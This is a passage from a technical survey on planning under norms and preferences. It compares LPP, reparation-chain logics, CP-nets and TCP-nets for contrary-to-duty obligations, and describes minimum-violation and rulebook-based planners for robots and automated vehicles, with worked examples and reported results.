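LPP therefore supports contrary-to-duty constraints when ranking plans, despite the claim that it does not. In their review, Gasparini and colleagues describe LPP by its lexicographic order and do not discuss the ranked lists. Yet they point out that a chain of contrary-to-duty norms can reproduce any ranking of worlds, and an LPP list has the form of such a chain. Bienvenu and colleagues mention that LPP can characterise norms for deontic reasoning, but do not work out an example.

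### Comparison with reparation chains

A more charitable reading of the claim is that LPP does not represent obligations that take effect when another obligation is violated. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006), published in the same year as LPP, does represent them. It uses a connective ⊗, where A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that B repairs the violation if A fails. Governatori and Rotolo describe ⊗ as a disjunction in which the order matters, because either A or B will satisfy the norm but A is preferred.

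The main difference from LPP is that the logic can build the chain itself. Suppose one norm requires the drone to watch, and another requires the helicopter to watch if the drone does not. An inference rule merges the two norms into "drone ⊗ helicopter". If a third norm requires the patrol boat to watch when neither aircraft does, the rule extends the chain to "drone ⊗ helicopter ⊗ patrol boat". In LPP, the designer has to notice that the norms belong together and write the list by hand. This is easy with three norms, but may not be with a long rulebook written by several people.

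A repeated alternative is redundant in both formalisms. In the logic, a chain reaches a second occurrence of A only if A has already failed. In an LPP list, a repeated alternative can never be the first one satisfied. The formalisms differ when a chain ends in something that is always true. For Governatori and Rotolo, such a chain requires nothing, since nobody can fail to fulfil it. In LPP, `always(drone)[0] ≫ true[0.5]` still favours the plans in which the drone stays.

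A later version of the logic makes explicit which obligations are in force. In *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (2016), Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues adopt the axiom that the first element of a chain is obligatory, and discuss others under which the second becomes obligatory once the first has failed. Under the latter axioms, "drone ⊗ helicopter" and the fact that the drone is not watching imply that the helicopter ought to watch. An LPP list does not support this inference because it only ranks trajectories. An operator who asks why the helicopter took off could be shown the list, which is more than PDDL3 offers, but the list does not distinguish duties from personal tastes.

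Governatori and colleagues also hold that a repaired situation, while not ideal, still complies with the norm. This suits rules where the repair is compensation, such as paying a late fee. It suits the holiday cottage example less well, because the owner of a white fence may still owe a fine for it. Governatori and colleagues therefore treat compensatory obligations as only one kind of contrary-to-duty obligation. The issue does not arise in LPP, because its values do not define where compliance ends.

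### Severity levels without weights

LPP can also keep grave violations beyond outweighing by minor ones, and it needs no separating weights to do so. Gasparini and colleagues object that its lexicographic order runs over single constraints, whereas theirs runs over severity levels computed from all the norms that a state violates. This is true of the most obvious encoding, which lists the five harbour norms one after another. But a designer can instead write one preference for each level:

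```
lex( interception [0]  ≫  interception or report [0.5],
     always(drone or helicopter) [0],
     O1 and O5 [0]  ≫  O1 or O5 [0.5] )
```

Here "interception" means that whenever a boat is detected, some agent eventually intercepts it, and "O1" and "O5" stand for compliance with those norms. The value of the last line is 0 if the team follows both minor norms, 0.5 if it follows one, and 1 if it follows neither.

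| What the team does | Values |
|---|---|
| Helicopter intercepts, drone watches | (0, 0, 0) |
| Drone intercepts, helicopter watches | (0, 0, 1) |
| Drone intercepts, nobody watches | (0, 1, 1) |
| Drone watches, nobody intercepts, a report goes out | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| Drone watches, nobody intercepts, no report | (1, 0, 0) |

The rows run from best to worst, in the same order that the PDDL3 weights 1, 3 and 6 produced. This order does not depend on the plan's length. Adding a third minor norm changes only the last line, whereas in PDDL3 it can raise the weights of all the more serious norms.

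`Leximin` would be a poor choice here because, applied to the five norms separately, it ranks plans by how many norms they satisfy. It would therefore rank letting the intruder through with a report (one violation) above having the drone intercept while the helicopter watches (two violations).

The level-by-level encoding requires somebody to work out the levels and write the alternatives within each. This takes one line for two norms on a level, but the number of combinations grows quickly as norms are added. According to a theorem in *On Domain-Independent Heuristics for Planning with Qualitative Preferences* (Baier and McIlraith, 2007), any combination built with conditionals, "and" and "or" is equivalent to a single ranked list, but removing the "and"s can make the list exponentially longer.

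LPP also cannot leave O1 and O5 uncompared, because every LPP preference yields a complete ordering of plans. The encoding above makes O1 and O5 equal, and any other would put one ahead of the other. Bienvenu and colleagues chose complete orderings deliberately. They note that decision theory usually assumes complete preferences, and that in some languages with partial orders, even deciding which of two outcomes is better is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

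Bienvenu and colleagues were reacting partly to PP, the language of Son and Pontelli (2004) from which they developed LPP. PP had properties, ranked alternatives and combinations, but its alternatives carried no values, so a user could not say that pizza is nearly as good as spaghetti. It also lacked variables, conditional preferences and the fourth layer. In PP, an "and" preference favours one plan over another only if the plan is strictly better on every part. An "or" preference requires it to be at least as good on every part and strictly better on one. Bienvenu and colleagues find these readings unnatural and object that they leave many plans uncompared.

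PP's "or" is rather attractive for norms, though. If each part is a single norm, it amounts to the subset rule that Gasparini and colleagues use when they know nothing about severity, so it ranks repairs correctly and does not rank O1 against O5. However, it cannot place O3 above both of them.

### Repeated lapses, chance and teams

Like PDDL3's `always` preferences, LPP does not distinguish repeated violations from a single one. The surveillance list has the value 1 whether nobody watches for one step or for twenty. Bienvenu and colleagues acknowledge that PDDL3's violation counts give it an advantage and suggest adding counts to LPP, but they warn that raw counts can mislead. For example, a recipe with two frozen ingredients out of seven is not obviously worse than a recipe with one out of two.

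Because LPP can nest its operators, a designer can get part of the way without counts:

```
always(drone)[0]  ≫
always(drone or not next(eventually(not drone)))[0.1]
```

The second alternative requires that no lapse is ever followed by another, so it holds if the drone is absent for at most one step. Further alternatives could allow two lapses, three, and so on, but each needs its own formula. Deadlines are also awkward to express because LPP has no clock times, so a formula for "report within five steps" has to spell out each step.

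Gasparini and colleagues are right that LPP is limited to deterministic problems, since a plan is a fixed sequence of actions and the initial state is completely known. They also call it a single-agent model but, as with PDDL3, one planner could compute actions for the whole team.

### How PPLAN searches for the best plan

The planner PPLAN, which Bienvenu and colleagues built to test LPP, starts from the initial state and extends partial plans one action at a time. After each action it rewrites the preference so that only the part still to be decided remains. This technique, called progression, saves the planner from re-examining the whole history of every partial plan. For instance, `always(drone)` stays as it is while the drone keeps watch and becomes false at the first lapse. The surveillance list is then

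```
false[0]  ≫  always(drone or helicopter)[0.5]
```

and what is left to satisfy is the repair. Governatori and colleagues consider an axiom with the same effect, which removes the first element of a reparation chain once it has failed and keeps the rest.

PPLAN gives each partial plan an optimistic value, calculated as if everything not yet ruled out will come true, and a pessimistic value, calculated as if everything not yet secured will fail. It always extends the partial plan with the best optimistic value, breaking ties by pessimistic value and then by plan length. When the drone leaves its post, the optimistic value worsens from 0 to 0.5, so PPLAN switches to any partial plans that could still achieve full compliance. It returns to the repair if those fail.

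No extension of a partial plan can do better than that plan's optimistic value, so the first complete plan to reach the front of the queue is the best one within the maximum length the user sets. Without this limit the search might never end, because PPLAN could keep extending a plan whose optimistic value assumes an outcome that can never occur.

Bienvenu and colleagues ran PPLAN on 60 versions of the dinner problem, most of which had optimal plans of six actions or fewer. They compared it with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, and depth-first search, which follows one line of action as far as it can. Both searches were given the optimal value in advance and could stop as soon as they matched it. PPLAN still examined fewer partial plans than either in 55 of the 60 cases, often by a factor of ten or more.

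In the other cases a short plan was optimal but not perfect. PPLAN found it quickly but had to keep searching to confirm that no plan was better. In one case it examined 16,878 partial plans, compared with 432 for breadth-first search. Adding a few common-sense rules, such as never driving twice in a row, cut PPLAN's count to 340. Norm-governed planning is likely to produce many such cases, since contrary-to-duty norms matter most when full compliance is impossible.

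Another weakness of the optimistic value is that it does not measure progress. A plan can never rule out `eventually(intercepted)`, because the interception might always come later. PPLAN therefore gives the same optimistic value to a plan in which the patrol boat has almost reached the intruder and one in which it has not left port. Baier and McIlraith address this with lookahead heuristics, which translate the temporal conditions into automata and estimate how many actions each alternative still needs, using a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. In some instances, this reduced the number of partial plans examined by a factor of ten.

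PPLAN was a proof of concept written in Prolog and could not compete with the planners at the 2006 competition. However, one of those planners, HPlan-P, used PPLAN's optimistic value to discard unpromising partial plans.

### Preferences over tasks

Bienvenu and colleagues (2011) extend LPP to preferences about whole procedures, such as a preference that Claire eventually clean the dishes if she cooks at home by a certain procedure. Rules about what should follow a procedure are also useful for repair, since repairs often consist of several actions.

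*HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2009) applies a similar idea to hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner uses the methods it is given to break a large task, such as arranging a trip, into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. The paper's planner, HTNPLAN-P, accepts PDDL3 preferences and extends them to refer to an action occurring and to a task or method beginning or ending. A user can ask to travel by train when the destination is close, or to finish arranging transport before starting on accommodation. In the harbour, a user could prefer that the helicopter's surveillance task begin when the drone's ends.

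HTNPLAN-P searches in rounds, each time looking for a plan better than the last. It discards partial plans whose optimistic score, a variant of PPLAN's, is already too poor. Sohrabi and colleagues compared two versions of HTNPLAN-P with SGPlan5 and HPlan-P, allowing 60 minutes per problem. The table shows how often each planner's plan was at least as good as every other planner's.

| Domain | Problems | HTNPLAN-P with look-ahead | HTNPLAN-P without | SGPlan5 | HPlan-P |
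|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 41 | 37 | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers | 20 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Trucks | 20 | 15 | 6 | 11 | 2 |

Part of HTNPLAN-P's advantage comes from the methods it receives as input, which describe how people usually carry out the tasks. SGPlan5 and HPlan-P had to discover this by search. Sohrabi and colleagues also wrote the methods for the trucks domain and designed the travel domain themselves. But both versions of HTNPLAN-P had the same methods, so the gap between them shows how much the look-ahead contributed. HTNPLAN-P returns to PDDL3's weighted metric for severity.

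## Conditional preference networks and contrary-to-duty obligations

In LPP, the designer must write out each ranked list. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, instead builds a ranking from small statements such as "with fish soup, I prefer white wine". Norms usually come as separate conditional rules too, so CP-nets seem a natural way to give them to a planner, but Gasparini and colleagues conclude that CP-nets cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations. Two years later, *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) presented a construction meant to express them, without citing the earlier objection. Both papers consider the same pattern of three norms, and their CP-nets rank the outcomes identically, but they disagree about whether this ranking represents the norms faithfully.

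### How a CP-net ranks outcomes

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) describes each outcome by the values of a set of variables. For each variable, the user names its parents, the other variables that affect the user's preference about it. The user then ranks the variable's values in a table for every combination of parent values. Each entry applies "all else being equal", so it compares only outcomes that agree on every other variable.

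In their simplest example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is therefore the parent of wine. To show that one dinner is better than another, we look for a chain of improving flips, each changing one variable to a value that its table ranks higher. Starting from vegetable soup with white wine, the diner can improve the dinner by switching to red wine, then to fish soup, then back to white wine. This chain passes through all four dinners, so it ranks them completely. If no chain connects two outcomes, the CP-net does not rank them against each other.

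Fish soup with red wine violates only the wine preference, and vegetable soup with red wine violates only the soup preference. The diner never said which violation was worse, but the CP-net ranks the violation on the parent variable, soup, as worse. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising. However, if the main course is a parent of soup, a dinner that violates only the main course preference is not always comparable with one that violates both the soup and wine preferences.

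Finding the best outcome is fast, even when circumstances have already fixed some variables. An algorithm works from parents to children and gives each free variable its best value. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is NP-hard in general, partly because a variable may have to flip back and forth. With five variables in a chain, the shortest proof that one outcome beats another can take nine flips.

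### The ranking of C1 to C3

Gasparini and colleagues test CP-nets on a stricter version of the surveillance norms, in which only one aircraft should be watching:

- C1: The drone must monitor the area.
- C2: If the drone is monitoring, the helicopter must not.
- C3: If the drone is not monitoring, the helicopter must.

C3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, with C1 as its primary obligation. The CP-net has two yes-or-no variables, and "drone monitors" is the parent of "helicopter monitors". If nobody is watching, launching the helicopter is an improvement because of C3. Adding the drone is then an improvement because of C1, and recalling the helicopter is an improvement because of C2. This gives a complete ranking:

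| Rank | Who monitors | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone only | none |
| 2 | Both | C2 |
| 3 | Helicopter only | C1 |
| 4 | Neither | C1, C3 |

The ranking correctly places the repair, the helicopter alone, below full compliance and above no surveillance. The objection is to the order of ranks 2 and 3, because nothing in the three norms implies that violating C1 is worse than violating C2. Gasparini and colleagues' own method leaves these two outcomes uncompared unless the designer ranks the norms by severity, and the designer can rank them either way.

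The CP-net also ranks "both" above "neither". Gasparini and colleagues agree that "neither" is the least compliant outcome, but their formal definition does not imply this without a severity order, because "neither" satisfies C2 and "both" does not.

They consider deleting the preference for C3 to remove the unwanted comparison, but the comparison comes from C1. Deleting the part of C1 that applies while the helicopter is monitoring would leave "both" and "helicopter only" uncompared. It would also leave "drone only" and "helicopter only" uncompared, so the preferences would give a planner no basis for choosing compliance over repair.

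No CP-net with only these two variables can avoid the problem. "Drone only" and "helicopter only" differ in both variables, so a chain of flips between them must pass through either "both" or "neither". It cannot pass through "neither", because "neither" must rank below "helicopter only". So any such CP-net that ranks compliance, repair and no surveillance correctly must also rank "both" above "helicopter only".

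### Cattown and its permissions

Calegari and colleagues treat an obligation as a social preference for complying over not complying, all else being equal. Their example is Cattown, whose mayor has banned dogs. A house must have a fence if it has a dog, and must not have a fence otherwise. These rules have the same form as C1 to C3, with "no dog" in place of "the drone monitors" and "fence" in place of "the helicopter monitors".

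Calegari and colleagues' main result about contrary-to-duty obligations is that a consistent CP-net, one in which no outcome is better than itself, can model them. This is an advantage over standard deontic logic, where the most literal rendering of such rules is contradictory. But consistency is a modest test here, because Boutilier and colleagues had already proved that every CP-net without cycles among its variables is consistent, and this one, with a single arrow, has none. Consistency also does not show that the rule-maker wanted every comparison in the ranking.

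The treatment of permission is more original. In Cattown, the rules explicitly permit people to have a cat or not, but no rule mentions bobcats. Calegari and colleagues model the explicit permission as indifference, so two outcomes that differ only in whether there is a cat are equally good. They model the lack of a rule as incomparability, so the CP-net does not compare any outcome that includes a bobcat with any outcome that does not.

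If no norm mentions which radio channel the team uses, this would leave a planner unable to compare a plan that uses channel 1 and obeys every norm with a plan that uses channel 2 and violates every norm. To avoid this, the designer has to declare indifference about everything the norms do not regulate. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022), in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic*, do this when they translate norms into CP-nets, on the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

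Gaps also matter for the original harbour norms O1 and O2, which do not specify whether the helicopter may fly while the drone is monitoring. If the CP-net has no preference there, launching the drone improves "helicopter only" to "both", but nothing connects "both" to "drone only". The CP-net therefore does not rank "drone only", where the drone alone complies, against "helicopter only", the repair. If the designer adds an explicit permission for the helicopter to fly or not while the drone is monitoring, "both" and "drone only" become equally good and rank above "helicopter only", which ranks above "neither". O1 and O2 require this ranking, so CP-nets with indifference can express an ordinary contrary-to-duty pair.

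*How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the Cattown paper, recommends the same kind of remedy for a rule about fence colour, namely adding a free choice of colour for houses that have no fence. It also replaces ordinary CP-nets with generalised ones (GCP-nets), whose tables may be incomplete.

### What "all else being equal" holds fixed

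The two sides disagree about what C1 means. When the drone joins a helicopter that is already monitoring, only one fact changes, but the team stops violating C1 and starts violating C2. Calegari and colleagues hold the other facts fixed, so on their definition of obligation, C1 itself implies that "both" is better than "helicopter only". Gasparini and colleagues compare the violations, so they count satisfying C1 as an advantage of "both" that violating C2 may offset.

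Calegari and colleagues' reading seems right for Cattown. It ranks a house with a pointless fence and no dog above a fenced house with a dog, and a mayor whose residents mainly object to dogs would presumably agree. More generally, people often see the primary duty as the important one and the conditional rules as details.

But this is not always so. Suppose C2 exists because two aircraft over the same small area might collide. The harbour's owners would then want "helicopter only" to rank above "both", but no CP-net with these two variables can represent that ranking while still ranking "drone only" above "helicopter only". The choice would arise in practice if the helicopter were already on watch and could not be recalled for an hour, and the CP-net would then rank launching the drone above keeping it on the ground.

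Chisholm's example has the same structure. A CP-net for it ranks turning up unannounced above staying at home and saying nothing, although the example's four sentences do not determine which is better. A norm's condition specifies when the norm applies, which is a poor guide to how serious a violation is.

The comparison is also hard to justify from Calegari and colleagues' premise that respecting a larger set of prescriptions is preferable. "Both" satisfies C1 and C3, while "helicopter only" satisfies C2 and C3, so neither set is larger.

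Gasparini and colleagues are therefore right that the CP-net adds a judgement about severity that a designer may not want. But their broader conclusion, that CP-nets cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, is too strong. The CP-net for C1 to C3 ranks the repair correctly, since the best remaining outcome when the drone is out of action is the one in which the helicopter takes over.

### Why importance relations do not help

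An extension called TCP-nets lets the user state that one variable is more important than another. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, give the example of a traveller who cares more about the length of a journey than about the choice of airline. If two outcomes differ only in these variables, the traveller prefers the one with the better journey length, whatever the airline. Importance can also be conditional. For instance, journey length may matter more only when the traveller has to give a talk the next day.

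Gasparini and colleagues point out that these statements require the two variables to be independent, so that the preference about each does not depend on the value of the other. C2 and C3 violate this requirement because they make the preference about the helicopter depend on the drone.

Dropping the requirement would not help much either. Importance statements can add comparisons but not remove them, so they cannot fix C1 to C3, where the problem is an extra comparison. If we started from the weakened network that leaves "drone only" and "helicopter only" uncompared, and then declared the drone more important, every outcome in which the drone monitors would rank above every outcome in which it does not, which would bring back the disputed comparison.

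Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that TCP-nets cannot specify some orderings of even two yes-or-no variables, and suggest merging the variables. A single variable for who is monitoring would have four values, and its table could rank "drone only" first and "helicopter only" above "neither", while leaving "both" and "helicopter only" uncompared. This works because their tables may contain partial orders. However, the designer must work out the ranking by hand, as in LPP, and merging *n* yes-or-no variables produces 2ⁿ values.

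Another way is to use one variable for each norm, with the values "satisfied" and "violated", and no arrows between the variables. Each improving flip then removes one violation, which gives the subset rule that Gasparini and colleagues use when they know nothing about severity. This rule does not rank "both" against "helicopter only". Because the variables are independent, the designer can also declare either C1 or C2 more important than the other.

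This encoding still cannot fully express severity, because an importance statement allows one grave violation to be exchanged for one lesser violation but not for two. If the designer declares O3 more important than O1 and O5, no chain of improvements leads from an outcome that violates only O3 to one that violates both O1 and O5, because no step increases the number of violations. The TCP-net therefore cannot rank reporting an intruder below intercepting it with the drone while the helicopter watches, as the harbour's severity order requires. Brafman and colleagues considered importance statements about more than two variables but left them out because they thought users would find them unnatural and reasoning would become harder.

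### Later work and uses in planning

The 2022 journal paper does not answer the objection about the extra comparison or cite Gasparini and colleagues, but it does clarify which inferences a CP-net supports. If the drone is not monitoring, we can fix that variable and conclude that the helicopter ought to monitor. But we cannot conclude from "the drone ought to monitor" and "if the drone is monitoring, the helicopter ought not to" that, whatever the drone does, the helicopter ought not to monitor.

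Holding all other facts fixed causes another difficulty in Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor's logic. In their example, a well-known puzzle, one must not kill, but anyone who kills must kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so no possible outcome contains a gentle killing without a killing. The ban on killing therefore does not rank a gentle killing against no killing at all. In the model that Loreggia and colleagues use to show that the rules are consistent, the repair (killing gently) is as good as compliance (not killing). Such dependencies are common in planning domains; the drone, for example, cannot intercept a boat without revealing its location. A CP-net can avoid this problem by using impossible outcomes as intermediate steps, provided that its tables cover them.

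Boutilier and colleagues limited CP-nets to single decisions whose outcomes are certain, and set aside preferences over sequences of states. A planner can use a CP-net to compare final states, or add variables that summarise a trajectory, such as "the drone monitored throughout". Such a variable has the same value whether the drone stopped monitoring once or twenty times. CP-nets also provide no way to weigh a minor violation that is sure to happen against a small risk of a grave one.

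Boutilier and colleagues also use planning to reason about preferences by turning the search for a chain of flips into a classical planning problem. The worse outcome is the initial state, the better one is the goal, and the improving flips are the actions.

They describe two applications, a system for arranging multimedia documents and a prototype meeting scheduler. Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues mention more recent work that models the preferences of software agents with CP-nets. They also propose measuring the distance between an agent's CP-net and one that represents the norms, to detect agents whose preferences depart from the rules. In one example, Bob, a dog owner in Cattown, disagrees with the ban but accepts the rule about fences. They do not test the idea in a planner.

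## Rulebooks and least-violating plans for automated vehicles

Some planners for automated vehicles enforce traffic rules by discarding every manoeuvre that would break one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that disables lane changes for overtaking whenever it detects a no-passing zone. If a lorry has broken down in that zone, the car behind it cannot get past. Minimum-violation planning assumes that the car may have to break some rule and looks for the least bad way to do so. It compares whole trajectories, so it can also account for how long a violation lasts.

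### Routes that break the least important rules

*Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that drives a robot to its goal while violating only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (Tůmová, 2013) gives a fuller account.

The algorithm represents each rule as an automaton that reads a route step by step and gets stuck if the route breaks the rule. A route's "level of unsafety" for a rule is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted for the rest to satisfy the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. Suppose a robot visits regions A, D, C, E, C and B in that order. The rule "never enter C" has weight 1 and requires deleting both visits to C, so the level is 2. The rule "enter D only after E" has weight 3 and requires deleting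 the single visit to D, so the level is 3.

To compute these levels, the algorithm adds a loop to every state of the automaton, which lets it skip any step by adding the rule's weight to the total. The smallest possible total for a path through the automaton then equals the level of unsafety. The algorithm combines all the automata with a map of the robot's possible moves and finds the shortest path through the resulting graph. The "length" of a path is a list of numbers, one for each priority class of rules and a last one for distance. Levels are added within a class, but the classes are compared lexicographically. Since these lists can be added up one step at a time, an ordinary shortest-path method can handle them without the separating weights that PDDL3 needs.

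Tůmová tested the method on a grid of 240 cells with three parallel roads. The higher class contained rules about the sidewalk, and the lower class contained rules about driving in the wrong direction.

| Obstacles | Sidewalk class | Direction class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| In the right lane of two roads | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| On all three roads | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Every road blocked | 3 | 1 | 20 |

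In the second case, the car took a detour instead of changing lanes around an obstacle, and it used the sidewalk only when there was no other route. Building the graph took about 8 minutes and searching it took 1 to 20 minutes, so this version was too slow to use while driving.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) replaces the grid with randomly sampled positions connected by curves that a car can drive. It measures most violations by duration. The planner finds a usable route early and then improves it. In one simulation, the violation score in the lowest class fell from 28.3 after 60 seconds of computing to 1.6 after 120 seconds, because the planner had found a much longer route that broke almost no rules.

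### What a rulebook is

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes the more general format that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the trajectories of everyone on the road. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may rank two rules equally or leave them uncompared.

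Censi and colleagues recommend scoring violations by severity. A speed rule that scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, like PDDL3's `always` preferences, does not distinguish minor violations from serious ones. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

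Under a rulebook, outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. If *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*, then *x* is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank them. When the rules are totally ordered by priority, this comparison gives the lexicographic order. Gasparini and colleagues use a similar comparison for norms.

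Suppose a cyclist has stopped in the lane ahead of the car, a case adapted from one of Censi and colleagues' examples. The most important rule is that the car must not remain blocked. Next come keeping clear of the cyclist and staying inside the lane line, which the rulebook does not rank against each other. Path length comes last. With invented numbers, the car's options might score as follows.

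| Trajectory | Blocked | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 m |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.7 m | 0 | 60 m |
| Cross the line, return promptly | 0 | 0 | 4 s | 62 m |
| Cross the line, return late | 0 | 0 | 9 s | 61 m |

Returning promptly is better than returning late, because it does worse only on path length and does better on the lane rule, which ranks higher. Squeezing past and crossing with a prompt return cannot be ranked against each other. They tie on the top rule, which concerns being blocked, and each does worse than the other on one of the two middle rules. Waiting is worse than all the other plans.

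If the designer then ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the line. With the opposite priority, it stays in its lane and passes with too little clearance. Censi and colleagues found the same two behaviours when planning a path around a stationary vehicle for their Renault Zoe test car. Because the rule about being blocked is at the top of the order in this example, the car would pass dangerously close rather than wait, so a real rulebook would need a rule about collisions above it.

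A rulebook can represent the harbour's severity order directly, with O3 and O4 at the top, O2 below them, and O1 and O5 at the bottom. Intercepting with the drone while the helicopter watches does worse on O1 and O5 than only reporting the intruder, but it ranks higher because it does better on O3. TCP-nets could not express this. Ranking O1 and O5 equally would have the same effect as leaving them uncompared, unless the designer also combined them into one score, for example by adding them.

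Designers can refine a rulebook by ranking rules that were not previously compared, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

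Strict priorities can have harsh consequences. In one experiment, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. With a single rule about collision speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and accepted a faster collision with a vehicle coming the wrong way. They argue that public debate and regulation should settle such priorities, rather than engineers.

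### A planner with twelve ranked rules

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for rules ranked in strict order of priority. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how quantities such as speed and distance change over time. The logic also provides a score for how badly a trajectory violates a formula. The first two of the 12 rules cover the vehicle's physical limits and collisions. Making way for an ambulance comes third, staying in lane sixth, and keeping to the schedule last.

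Lexicographic comparison works poorly with finely graded scores. If one trajectory scores 3.005 on the first rule and another 3.006, that negligible difference determines which ranks higher, even if their scores on the second rule are 100 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore round each score to one of a few levels, then write the levels side by side as the binary digits of a single number.

In the paper's small example, collision gets one binary digit, progress three and lane keeping two. A trajectory with levels 0, 1 and 1 becomes 000101, or 5, while one that hits an obstacle, with levels 1, 4 and 0, becomes 110000, or 48. Lower is better. This is a weighted sum with weights 32, 4 and 1, and it preserves the priorities exactly because each rule has a fixed maximum level. The designer does not need to know how long the plan will be, as they would with PDDL3. However, the planner ignores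 differences within a level, so a less important rule can occasionally reverse the order that a more important rule would give two trajectories.

To find a good trajectory, the planner tries many random variations in steering and acceleration, moves towards the best ones, and repeats this with ever smaller variations. Halder and colleagues tested it on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios against the usual method, which optimises one rule at a time while holding the more important rules at their best values. With the same sampling technique, the usual method failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the others, the two methods found almost equally good trajectories, but the new one took 0.38 seconds on average and the usual one 4.9. But the simulated car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds before it needs another, so the new planner is still too slow to run live at that rate.

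Other planners gain speed in different ways. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that a hierarchy with *N* levels can require up to 2ᴺ separate optimisations, and presents a method that needs only two and runs about 7 to 10 times a second. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) replace strict priority with a sum of weighted penalties in four tiers. Their planner has a median solving time of 28 milliseconds, but a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a safety violation. It also squares each violation, so small ones add almost no penalty.

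In 150 scenarios from recorded traffic, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of a replay of the human driver. However, compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.1 points for the rule about staying on the drivable surface. The planner records how far it violated each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can check afterwards which rules it violated.

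Two recent papers loosen other assumptions. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats each violation score as random, with probabilities that depend on what the car does. In its example, a pedestrian may step into the road because a car that slows down seems to be yielding. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets priorities depend on the situation, so that an ambulance on duty may rank making progress above following the direction of traffic. All these planners control a single vehicle, although a rulebook could equally well score the joint outcome of the harbour team.

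### "If you crossed the line, return promptly"

This is a contrary-to-duty rule, and a graded score can achieve much of the same effect. If the lane rule counts seconds over the line, staying in lane scores 0, a prompt return 4 and a late return 9. The repaired violation then ranks between compliance and the unrepaired violation without a second rule. Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner behaved this way on a golf cart in Singapore. After overtaking a stalled vehicle, the cart returned to its own lane, even though the road curved and the shortest path would have cut through the oncoming lane.

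The choice of score affects whether the car returns to its lane. Halder and colleagues found that the greatest distance outside the lane is a poor measure, because once the car has reached that distance, turning back does not improve the score. Measuring only the time spent outside was worse. In a simulated intersection, the car drove off the road to make way for an ambulance and never returned, probably because the planner looked only 3 seconds ahead and gave no credit for a partial return. Starting back therefore did not improve the score unless the car could return fully within that time. With a score that combined distance and time, the car returned quickly.

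Other rules can also discourage a prompt return to the lane. Reyes Castro and colleagues simulated a road with two obstacles in the right lane. When they scored only the time spent driving in the wrong direction, the car returned to its lane between the obstacles. They then added a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted line. Returning now scored 87.4, worse than the 84.1 for staying in the oncoming lane, so the car stayed there. That may be sensible driving, but a designer who considers a prompt return obligatory would have to specify that separately.

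A separate rule could count the seconds the car spends over the line after the first five. Its score is zero if the car never crosses, so it applies only after a violation. It can also have its own priority. A designer might rank avoiding a brief crossing below keeping clear of a cyclist, and avoiding a long stay in the oncoming lane above it. A single score at a single rank cannot express this. However, placing the new rule anywhere but at the bottom may reverse existing preferences, and nothing in the rulebook marks it as a response to a breach of the lane rule.

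A repair needs its own rule when it is a different kind of act from the one the original rule measures. A score for how close the patrol boat came to an intruder doesn't reflect whether it reported to headquarters, just as a count of seconds over the line doesn't reflect whether the vehicle signalled.

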